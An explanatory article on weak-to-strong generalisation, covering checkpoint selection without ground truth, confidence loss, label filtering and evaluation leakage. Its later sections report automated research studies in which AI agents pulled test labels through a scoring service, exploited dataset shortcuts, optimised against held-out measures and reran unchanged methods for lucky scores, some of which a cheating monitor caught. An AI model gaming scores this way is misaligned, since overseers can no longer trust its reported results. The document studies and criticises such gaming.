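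The best penalty depends on this smoothness. The following example takes a variance exponent of 2, very large models and n weak labels. The supervisor has so little penalty that its error does not shrink as n grows. Working through the formulas for two truths gives these rates, ignoring constants:

| Truth | Best penalty for the student | Error with that penalty | Error with the other truth's best penalty |
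|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (r = 1) | n^0.6 | n^−0.8 | n^−0.5 |
| Rough (r = 0.25) | Constant | n^−0.5 | n^−0.2 |

With 10,000 labels, the wrong penalty would raise the error on the rough truth from about 0.01 to 0.16. Both wrong choices still beat the supervisor eventually, because the supervisor's error never shrinks. As with the stopping window in random-feature networks, some improvement is possible without knowing the truth, but the best improvement requires information about it. A better supervisor narrows the range of helpful penalties, and the limits of that range depend on how smooth the truth is.

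In Wu and colleagues' model, no student can improve the rate at which error falls if the supervisor has the best possible size and penalty. Oliveira and Paquette's student can improve on an optimal supervisor because they optimise the supervisor only for a fixed number of features, and its limited size leaves random error for the student to remove. Wu and colleagues also let the supervisor's size vary, so in their model a student can improve the rate only if the supervisor has the wrong size or penalty. An experimenter who may use ground truth to tune the supervisor could have corrected that directly.

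## How can a checkpoint be chosen without ground truth?

A supervisor without ground truth can compare checkpoints using the weak labels, fix the length of training in advance, or watch how the student's own answers change. It can also change the training so that the choice of checkpoint matters less. Each approach relies on an assumption about the supervisor's errors that the supervisor cannot fully check. Burns and colleagues measured the oracle gap for only two of these approaches, early stopping on weak labels and training with the confidence loss.

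### Early stopping on weak labels

Weak-label early stopping is biased towards imitation, because a student that copies every weak label gets the highest possible score but has a PGR of 0. The rule can therefore favour a later, less accurate checkpoint, as it did in the earlier example of the student that peaked at 72%.

The formulas for accuracy and agreement show when this happens. Let w again be the supervisor's accuracy. Between two checkpoints, let Δc be the change in the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats, and Δe the change in the share of errors it repeats. On yes-or-no questions:

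change in accuracy = wΔc − (1 − w)Δe

change in agreement = wΔc + (1 − w)Δe

Agreement rises with both c and e, while accuracy rises with c and falls with e, so the rule picks the better checkpoint when only c changes and the worse one when only e changes. If both rise, the rule picks the later checkpoint, which is less accurate whenever e has risen more than w/(1 − w) times as much as c. That ratio is 1.5 for a supervisor who is right 60% of the time and 9 for one who is right 90% of the time, so with a weaker supervisor, a smaller rise in e is enough to make the rule pick the less accurate checkpoint.

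Even so, the rule closed about a third of the median oracle gap on the language tasks, 5 points of PGR out of 15. It probably works by detecting memorisation. A student that memorises individual weak labels gets worse at predicting held-out weak labels, because the details it memorised do not recur in them. The rule misses students that learn the weak labels' systematic errors, because those errors also appear in the held-out labels and learning them improves the student's predictions.

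Research on noisy labels makes this distinction precise. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, study validation sets whose labels contain the same kind of errors as the training labels. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and each label is wrong with probability η, with all wrong answers equally likely. Then:

disagreement with the noisy labels = true error rate × (1 − kη/(k − 1)) + η

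As long as η is below (k − 1)/k, disagreement with the noisy labels rises with the true error rate. With enough validation data, the checkpoint that best matches the noisy labels is therefore the most accurate. On yes-or-no questions with 40% of labels flipped at random, a student with 70% accuracy would match 54% of the labels and one with 80% accuracy would match 56%. The more accurate student still scores higher, but the ten-point gap in accuracy shrinks to a two-point gap in agreement, which a small validation set could easily miss.

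Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of noise gives this guarantee for every task and every set of checkpoints. Chen, Ye and colleagues had earlier proved that noisy validation sets are reliable when the chance of an error depends only on the true answer (*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2020). Toner and Storkey's theorem implies that this earlier result needs further conditions on the data or the classifiers.

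In practice, the method works in more cases than the guarantee covers. Toner and Storkey trained image classifiers with six loss functions on ten noisy datasets, several of which had non-uniform errors. In 93% of the combinations, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on correct ones, or close enough that the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The two rules gave different results when the noise was not *class-preserving*, meaning that for some inputs the true answer was not the most likely label. For example, a picture of a wolf might be more likely to be labelled "dog" than "wolf".

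A weak supervisor's errors violate this condition. A trained model always gives the same answer to the same question, so when it gets a question wrong, it never supplies the correct label. The good results on noisy images are therefore weak evidence that early stopping on weak labels finds the best student.

How the supervisor measures agreement also matters, because using some measures means stopping training too soon. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trains language models to do multi-step tasks by imitating a teacher's demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, the student assigned the highest probability to held-out demonstrations after the first epoch, but it solved the most tasks after the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint by that probability would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. Burns and colleagues avoided this particular problem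 by comparing answers instead of probabilities.

Reporting results under several selection rules would show how well stopping on weak labels works for a given task. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) does this for noisy labels, reporting the best test accuracy, the average over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch that scored best on noisy validation labels.

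### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used weak-label early stopping throughout its replication, in which Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. The four-way data split described earlier kept ground truth away from the student until the final test. The students still beat their supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, so the basic weak-to-strong effect does not depend on an oracle. EleutherAI did not report the best checkpoint in each run, so its results do not show how much more accurate that checkpoint would have been than the one the rule selected.

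EleutherAI then tried to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training, mostly without success:

- **Retraining on the student's labels.** The trained student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- **Changing the loss.** Three alternatives to the standard loss were not convincingly better. One was a version of the confidence loss, discussed below.
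- **Using simple classifiers.** EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations. It used them to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, and to discard the roughly 10% of examples where they disagreed most with the weak label. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary training, although some did better on a few datasets.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That may be true for this pair of models, but the original experiments found the clearest declines in accuracy when the student was far larger than its supervisor. When the gap in size is modest, there is less imitation for any method to prevent.

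### A fixed length of training

An experimenter can avoid the bias of choosing a checkpoint with weak labels by fixing the length of training in advance. They could find a good length on other tasks with known answers and use it unchanged on the task that nobody can check. This assumes that students start to copy the weak labels' errors at about the same point in training on both kinds of task.

The original experiments give reasons to doubt that assumption. Accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor, so a training length tuned on a small gap between the two could be too long for a large one. The gap between people and a superhuman model could be larger than any available for tuning. The kind of error also matters, since students learned the wrong labels on long questions much sooner than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes.

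Stopping times carry over to some extent between runs on the same task. In Lu and Yan's experiments with anomaly detectors, about half of the oracle's advantage remained when the random seed changed. Transfer between different tasks is a harder test, and Burns and colleagues do not report one, so it is unknown how much of the oracle gap would close by reusing a stopping time from another task.

Even the ideal training length might leave a substantial error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses brief training on weak labels as a compromise between the model's prior knowledge and the content of the labels. Both are biased, and a mixture of two biased sources is generally still biased. A good stopping time limits the damage from each bias but removes neither, and in this analysis more weak labels would not bring the student's predictions to the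 truth.

### Watching the student's own answers

Label Wave, a method by Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, needs neither correct labels nor held-out examples. It looks for the moment when the model's answers stop settling down:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples on which the model's answer differs from its answer one epoch earlier.
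2. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth out random variation.
3. Save the model each time the average reaches a new low.
4. Stop when the average has failed to reach a new low a set number of times, and return the last saved model.

Early in training, the model learns simple patterns and its answers become more stable. When it starts to fit mislabelled examples, adjusting to one example changes its answers to others, and the number of changes rises. Test accuracy tends to be highest when the number of changes is at its low point between these two phases.

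Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave mostly on images, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Across different datasets, networks and training settings, the chosen model's test accuracy was 0.13 to 0.93 points below the best in the run. On CIFAR-10 images with 40% of labels changed at random, it averaged 81.6%, against 81.8% for the best checkpoint. Holding out 20% of the training data as a noisy validation set and using it to choose the checkpoint gave 78.9%, partly because the model then had fewer examples to learn from. These figures show how far Label Wave remained from the oracle, but not what share of the oracle gap it closed.

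Label Wave was tested on random errors, errors that depended on the image, and mistakes by human annotators, but not on labels from a weaker model, whose errors follow patterns that the student may be able to learn smoothly. In the earlier model with two patterns, both the correct pattern and the supervisor's mistaken one approach their final values ever more slowly, so the student's predictions change less and less throughout training. If Label Wave measured the size of those changes, it would find no turning point and would return a student that copies the supervisor.

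Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Label Wave may fail if training has no unstable phase, as with very few wrong labels or strong regularisation, but add that early stopping might not be necessary in those cases. In weak-to-strong training it may still be necessary, because a smooth run may mean that the student is steadily learning its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their students for only one to five epochs, depending on the task, so Label Wave would probably need checkpoints from within an epoch. Its algorithm allows this, but the change would need separate testing.

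A second label-free rule finds the checkpoints' most common answer to each held-out question, then keeps the checkpoint that matches these answers most often. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested this rule on 60 training runs in which language models learned maths from reference solutions. Selecting this way gave accuracy 0.85 points higher than selecting by validation loss, but only 0.15 points higher than using the final checkpoint (95% interval −0.08 to 0.37).

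Choosing by accuracy on about 300 questions with correct answers did no better, gaining 0.01 points over the final checkpoint. With good training labels, the final checkpoint is evidently hard to improve on. Weak labels leave more room for improvement, but they also make the rule less reliable, because if most of the saved checkpoints come from after the student began copying the supervisor's errors, the most common answers will include those errors.

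### Ranking checkpoints and ending training

Label Wave uses the same signal to rank checkpoints and to decide when to end training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared validation criteria and found that a signal can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image collections, all with correct labels. In one procedure, they completed every run and then chose a checkpoint. In the other, they ended the run after 20 epochs without improvement.

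No criterion was best in every setting, and their ranking often changed between the two procedures. The table shows one case from the tabular datasets, where the score of interest was macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. Each percentage is a shortfall from the best test score in the full run, as a share of that score. In 95% of the runs, the shortfall was no larger than the figure shown.

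| Criterion on the validation set | Full run, then choose | Stop after 20 epochs without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 17% | 43% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 31% | 34% |

Macro-F1 was the better criterion for ranking a complete set of checkpoints but the worse one for deciding when to stop training, because it can stay flat for many epochs before rising again. An early-stopping rule with limited patience ends training during that plateau.

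A supervisor who is able to complete the planned run should therefore do so and choose a checkpoint afterwards. This prevents a premature stop but does not correct the bias of the weak labels. A premature stop might even help if it came before the student had learned the supervisor's errors. Apicella and colleagues tested no language models, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. Their results do suggest that the choice of criterion deserves attention, since Burns and colleagues used accuracy against the weak labels and EleutherAI used AUROC.

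### The confidence loss

Choosing the right checkpoint matters less if the student does not decline late in training. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced aims for this by rewarding the student for standing by its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from a target. The rounded answer is 1 if the student's probability of "true" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns from the weak labels first, and its own rounded answers count more as α rises.

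This is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement an 80% probability of being true and the student gives it 30%. Plain training pulls the student towards 80%. With a threshold of 50%, the student's answer rounds to 0, so when α is 0.75 the blended target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, which makes the student more confident in its own answer that the statement is false.

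The same arithmetic suggests why longer training does less harm. Under plain training, a student that fits its targets perfectly copies the supervisor. With α at 0.75, a student that answers "false" never gets a target above 0.25, however certain the supervisor is, so the student can keep disagreeing indefinitely. This reasoning treats each question separately, but in a real network an adjustment for one question also affects the others.

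This change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap in model size was widest. For large gaps in model size, it also cut the oracle's advantage over weak-label early stopping by roughly two-thirds, from 15 points to about 5. However, these two figures use different oracles, because each compares a student with the best checkpoint from its own kind of training.

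The method assumes that when the student confidently disagrees with its supervisor, the student is usually right. If the student is wrong, the loss reinforces its mistake. Burns and colleagues found that the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

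The loss also needs a rounding threshold. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as "true", which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions, which could introduce the supervisor's bias. This adjustment had little effect in most settings but made a significant difference in a few. It is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it does not apply directly to generating text.

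EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps. It beat standard cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but a test of the average improvement gave a p-value of 0.135, and a rank-based test gave 0.079. A test that counted only how many datasets improved would give about 0.013, so some of the five declines must have been large compared with the improvements.

These results do not contradict the original ones, because EleutherAI estimates that its models correspond to a size range where the loss had little effect in the original experiments. The evidence for large gains therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

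Other changes to the loss have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues found that a loss designed for noisy labels did not improve on cross-entropy, which is further evidence that a weak supervisor's errors differ from ordinary label noise. Lang and colleagues mention more recent proposals that change how the loss measures the distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels, to make the student more tolerant of errors.

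### Filtering the weak labels

Another way to limit imitation is to remove wrong labels before the student learns them. The two-stage method of Shi and colleagues, described earlier, keeps only the maths questions on which the supervisor's ten answers agree often enough. The second stage trains a new copy of the strong model on this data plus the first student's consistent answers to the discarded questions.

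The supervisors were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Deepseek 7B Chat, each paired with a much larger model from the same family. The table gives the best PGR for each stage.

| Student | Test | Plain training | After filtering | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 7.2% | 98.6% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH500 | 36.2% | 112.8% | 121.3% |
| Deepseek 67B | GSM8K | 51.4% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
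| Deepseek 67B | MATH500 | 65.9% | 119.5% | 126.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. The clearest accuracy gain was for Deepseek on GSM8K, from 62.4% to 72.9%. On MATH500, its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 21.8%, or 25 more correct answers out of 500.

Strict filtering removes many of the harder questions because the supervisor is most consistent on easy ones. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability dropped from 10.8% to 4.3%. The second stage brings some of the harder questions back, but this helps only if the first student's answers are selected carefully. When the researchers added all of those answers without filtering them, accuracy stayed the same or fell at each of the four thresholds they tried.

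The best threshold differed between tasks, and Shi and colleagues offer no automatic way to find it. On GSM8K with Llama 3, the choice was not critical. Accuracy after the second stage ranged from 80.7% to 81.5% across the four first-stage thresholds, and even the lowest accuracy corresponds to a PGR of about 107%. Picking the best of the four therefore accounts for at most 14 points of a PGR improvement of more than 110 points.

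Filtering by consistency assumes that a wrong supervisor will also be inconsistent. This is plausible for careless slips in a long calculation, since different slips usually lead to different answers. But a misconception that produces the same wrong answer ten times passes the filter, and such regular errors may be the easiest for the student to learn.

Yes-or-no questions offer less protection because they have only one wrong answer. On both language tasks and chess, Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI tried discarding suspicious labels and found no improvement over ordinary training.

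Shi and colleagues trained each student for two epochs and did not compare checkpoints within a run, so the effect of filtering on the oracle gap is unknown. They present filtering as a remedy for overfitting to the supervisor, but more accurate labels would raise the final score even if the student's accuracy had never fallen during training. Accuracy curves for students trained with and without the filter would show whether the gain comes from less overfitting or from better labels.

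## How else can ground truth leak into a weak-to-strong result?

*Evaluation leakage* occurs whenever ground truth meant only for scoring influences the model or method being scored. Experimenters can use ground truth to choose the training method, even if they never use it to choose a checkpoint. Correct answers can also be in the data the student trains on before it sees any weak labels.

### Tuning the method

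Suppose a researcher tries ten loss functions, stops every run by the weak labels, and publishes the loss with the highest test score. The stopping rule is permissible, but the researcher has used ground truth to choose the loss. Burns and colleagues acknowledge some exposure of this kind, since they scored students against ground truth "many times while iterating on methods".

As a safeguard, the researchers held out some models and tasks, but their two descriptions of this differ. In a footnote, they say they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. In an appendix, they say they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets, holding out GPT-4 and "most" of the datasets. That leaves 14 datasets, or 64%, which is more than "about half". The most likely explanation is that the two statements cover different activities.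 The researchers may have tuned settings on eight datasets and looked at results on two or three others while developing their methods. "About half" could also be loose rounding. Either way, ground truth from at least eight datasets shaped the methods, and roughly 11 to 14 datasets played no part.

The published medians pool all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. A median over the other 14 would have been a cleaner headline figure. Burns and colleagues also plot each dataset separately, with numbers in place of names, and identify those used for tuning as 5 to 12, so a reader can compare the two groups.

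Holding out GPT-4 protects the best-known results, in which GPT-4 is the student. But the paper doesn't explain why the confidence loss puts more weight on the student's own answers for "the largest student models". The plural suggests that the researchers may have chosen the higher weight using models just below GPT-4, which would keep GPT-4 held out.

Chess and reward modelling have less protection against leakage, because each is a single task with no held-out datasets. Burns and colleagues also selected, to some extent, which method to feature on which task. Their main bootstrapping results are on chess. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. They report this openly and list ten further approaches, most of which did no better than plain fine-tuning, so the three featured improvements came from a pool of about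 thirteen.

### Reusing a test set

How much harm repeated scoring does depends on whether earlier scores influence later attempts. Let n be the number of test questions and k the number of candidates scored on them. If the researcher fixes all k candidates before seeing any score, the largest gap between a test score and the true accuracy is of order

√(log k / n)

If each candidate may depend on the scores of earlier ones, the worst case is of order

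√(k / n)

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.7 and the second by 10. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives both bounds. The underlying theory, adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which draws the same contrast in terms of sample size. For a given precision, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if they are fixed in advance, but in proportion to the number if they are adaptive and the analyst reads averages straight off the data.

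To see where the difference comes from, suppose a set of candidates answers 1,000 balanced yes-or-no test questions at random, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. One researcher reports the highest-scoring candidate. Another reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below 50%, then combines all the candidates by majority vote. After the reversals, each candidate is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote adds up these slight advantages.

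| Random candidates scored | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

On new questions, every entry in the table would fall back to 50%. The second researcher used the scores only once, to build the final vote. Dwork and colleagues also point out that a single round of adaptivity is enough to break the usual guarantees.

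These are worst cases, and ordinary research can stay far from them. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images that researchers have scored models on thousands of times. Feldman and colleagues note that the best models still do well on newly collected images, and they give as one reason that tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Their strongest deliberate attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, gained only about 3 points from 5,000 scores. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found efficient procedures that reach the theoretical maximum for such attacks, which also shrinks as the number of categories grows.

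Weak-to-strong experiments have less of this protection, since most of them use yes-or-no questions. Evidence from competitions is also less reassuring. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one test set during a contest and ranks them at the end on another. Dwork and colleagues report that the second set frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first. Contestants are trying to raise their scores, which may explain why they overfit more than researchers who mostly want a good image classifier.

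Two technical remedies limit what an analyst can learn about individual test answers. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to each reported result lets analysts reliably answer many more adaptive questions with the same dataset. Feldman and colleagues describe reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

### Correct answers in the data

Ground truth can leak in during pretraining, before any evaluation. The student in a language experiment is pretrained on a great deal of human writing, some of which covers the task. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*, and think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ. A superhuman model might have skills that no text demonstrates, and those could be harder to draw out.

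The strong ceiling model was pretrained on the same text, so pretraining leakage does not automatically raise PGR. It does if pretraining has made the task so familiar that the strong model can identify it even from poor labels. Burns and colleagues suspect that this familiarity helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best on the kinds of questions that appeared in pretraining.

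Chess has a milder version of the problem. The pretraining data included games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, which is well above a beginner's level. The student has therefore seen good moves, but not always the best ones, which the puzzles require.

In reward modelling, ground truth leaks through the replies used for generative fine-tuning, some of which came from people or stronger models. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave this to future work.

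Class balance is a smaller leak. When one answer made up more than 55% of a language dataset, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples with that answer until both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the correct labels. The confidence loss relies on this balance when it treats half of each batch as "true". Suppose a supervisor labels 65% of a balanced dataset "true". The loss pulls the student's share of "true" answers back towards 50%, correcting some of the supervisor's bias with information that didn't come from the supervisor. The balancing usually made little difference to the main confidence loss, but two simpler confidence losses gave poor results on very unbalanced data or without the balancing step.

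One result in the paper uses ground truth openly and is easy to misread. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on its activations with correct labels. The probe averaged 78% on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for fine-tuning on ground truth. This tested whether training on weak labels makes the true answers easier to read from the model's activations, and it does. But 78% is not a weak-to-strong score, because a supervisor without correct labels could not train that probe.

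### The ImageNet experiment

Burns and colleagues used image models to test whether weak-to-strong training works without pretraining leakage. The strong models were trained with DINO, which uses no labels, so pretraining gave them no examples of how people classify images. AlexNet, a much older network, supplied the weak labels. The students were linear probes on the DINO models, trained on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 10,000.

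| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalisation does not require a student that has already seen labelled answers or human discussion of the task. This experiment cannot be used to measure how much leakage adds to the language results, because the models, data and type of training all differ. A linear probe is also less able to copy AlexNet's mistakes than a network whose layers are all being fine-tuned. The two probes were trained for different numbers of epochs without explanation, so ground truth could still have leaked through the choice of training length.

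### Automated researchers with unlimited scoring

The risk from adaptive reuse became much more concrete in April 2026, when Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The agents worked separately but shared code and findings, and each began from a different, deliberately vague research direction.

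The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Half of the testing used held-out examples from the two training datasets, and the rest used two other datasets. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the two researchers who had tuned earlier methods for a week.

The agents' workspaces contained no correct labels, but the agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. The 0.97 is therefore a validation score, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. It is the best result of a long search in which every score could influence the next attempt, and in that kind of search the worst-case bound grows like √(k/n).

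One agent repeatedly used the model with the best-scoring random seed to train the next generation. Part of that model's advantage is luck on the test questions, which would disappear on new ones. But some seeds do produce better models, and the test scores help identify them, so using the best scorer to train its successors brings ground truth into the training itself. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of models trained with 16 different seeds. This is a legitimate use of many seeds because averaging reduces luck instead of selecting for it.

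Agents also obtained some of the test labels through the scoring service.

Other shortcuts did not use the supervisor's labels. When checking answers to maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. When checking code, agents ran it against tests. A high PGR obtained this way is not evidence of how well a model learns from weak labels. Wen and colleagues had limited the main search to chat preferences partly because that task was harder to exploit.

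Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries like these. Disqualifying them removes the shortcuts but not the bias from picking the best of many legitimate methods on the same test. Wen and colleagues also found that capping the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and the hacks returned.

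### Was the human comparison fair?

Wen and colleagues do not say how often the two researchers could check their test scores, so it is unclear whether the same kind of tuning raised the 0.23. If the researchers checked rarely, some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 comes from unequal access to ground truth.

The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result is good evidence that a large, cheap automated search can far outdo a week of manual tuning on this metric, but much weaker evidence about how people would have done with the same time, freedom and feedback.

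### Do the agents' methods work elsewhere?

The best evidence against worries about the test set is that some of the methods worked on other data. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to the maths and code tasks. The method with the highest chat score reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic describes the code score as double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much poorer for code.

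Luck on the chat questions cannot explain a PGR of 0.94 on maths, but ground truth may have leaked into the transfer test too. Wen and colleagues kept the methods' components fixed but allowed new hyperparameter settings for each dataset, and they do not say which scores they used for tuning. If they used test scores, the maths and code results also benefited from ground truth, though through a much shorter search.

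Testing on somewhat different examples may not be enough. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also did well on test questions meant to differ from the training data, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) supports this advice for models that predict human preferences. Existing weak-to-strong methods often came close to the ceiling on held-out examples from the training dataset, but were fragile on datasets with other annotators and preference styles.

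In the hardest test, Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and updates those estimates as the student trains. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* treats this as the study's central weakness and says the results "vanished in production".

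That criticism has some merit, but the trial was narrow. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective", whereas the technical report calls it one of their top ideas and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the top score of 0.97. The best-scoring method therefore seems not to have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to asking Sonnet 4 for its initial preferences as a forced choice between A and B, which they say gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. They did not test richer ways of asking.

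The agents probably found better methods for this pair of small models, but the best one would likely score below 0.97 on fresh chat questions. It is still unclear whether any of the methods helps a large model. No outside group appears to have published a replication, although Anthropic has released the code and data.

Arcadia Impact reports similar behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three of its alignment team's automated research projects. In each project, four to six Claude agents submitted work that was scored on a held-out measure. During one run, an agent dismissed the public measure as uninformative and optimised directly against the held-out one. Another agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row, hoping for a lucky result. In the run that Arcadia considers its most successful,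 the agents reached the maximum official score almost at once, so they built harder tests of their own.

A reader's comment on the same post suggests that announcing a separate final test is not enough to change this. The commenter told an agent that only an unseen test set mattered, but the agent's last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, aimed at the validation score.

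*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in research that people find hard to check, errors in automated work are likely to be harder to identify than errors in human work, partly because automated work is under more pressure to win human approval. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid some of this danger because they have a numerical score. But if agents can check the score without limit, their work is under the same kind of pressure to raise it.

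### Held-out tests in the August 2026 follow-up

A later study from the same programme separates the uses of test data more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small language models. The agents again improved their methods by watching scores, although this is not a weak-to-strong experiment because no weaker model supplies the labels.

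For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test examples, and a separate program scored the models they trained. The study used three sets of measurements:

| Measurement | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks whose scores the agents saw | Guiding the search and ranking the methods |
| One benchmark hidden from the agents | Choosing one of the leading methods for further tests |
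| Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model | Testing the chosen method |

Chen and colleagues explain that the hidden benchmark becomes a validation set once researchers use it to help choose a method. Petri is the real test in the main experiments because nobody used it to choose anything. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every combination of behaviour and conversation length. The hidden benchmark also allows one clean comparison, because its scores played no part in ranking methods on the visible benchmarks. The method ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

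The visible scores are still inflated because each winning score is the best of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues call "biased upwards". Their human comparison is also more cautious than the April study's. They do not treat it as direct, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports that a system monitoring for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One lucky rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

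Some of the hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. For power-seeking, the agents optimised on some games from a text-adventure collection, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. Petri was also independent only in the main experiments. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide the search. Its best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was used both to select that attempt and to score it, the 65% is again a validation result.

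## When is it fair to use ground truth to choose a checkpoint?

It is fair to choose a checkpoint using ground truth when the reported score measures how much a better stopping rule could gain, because that measurement requires it. A score that describes a training method a supervisor could use should not depend on labels the supervisor would lack. The hardest case is a supervisor who can get correct answers to a few questions at great expense. That supervisor may fairly use the answers to choose a checkpoint, but would often gain more by training the student on them.

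### Never in a reported method

The argument for never using ground truth to choose a checkpoint is that a supervisor without correct answers cannot follow a method that says to stop at the most accurate checkpoint. Burns and colleagues took this view of their own oracle results.

Researchers in domain generalisation had the same dispute a few years earlier. They train a classifier on several kinds of image, or domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a domain it has not seen, such as sketches. If they choose a model using validation images from the training domains, they may pick the wrong one, but images from the test domain are supposed to stay unseen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) criticises some researchers for not reporting how they chose their settings, because readers could not rule out that the test data had guided the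 choice.

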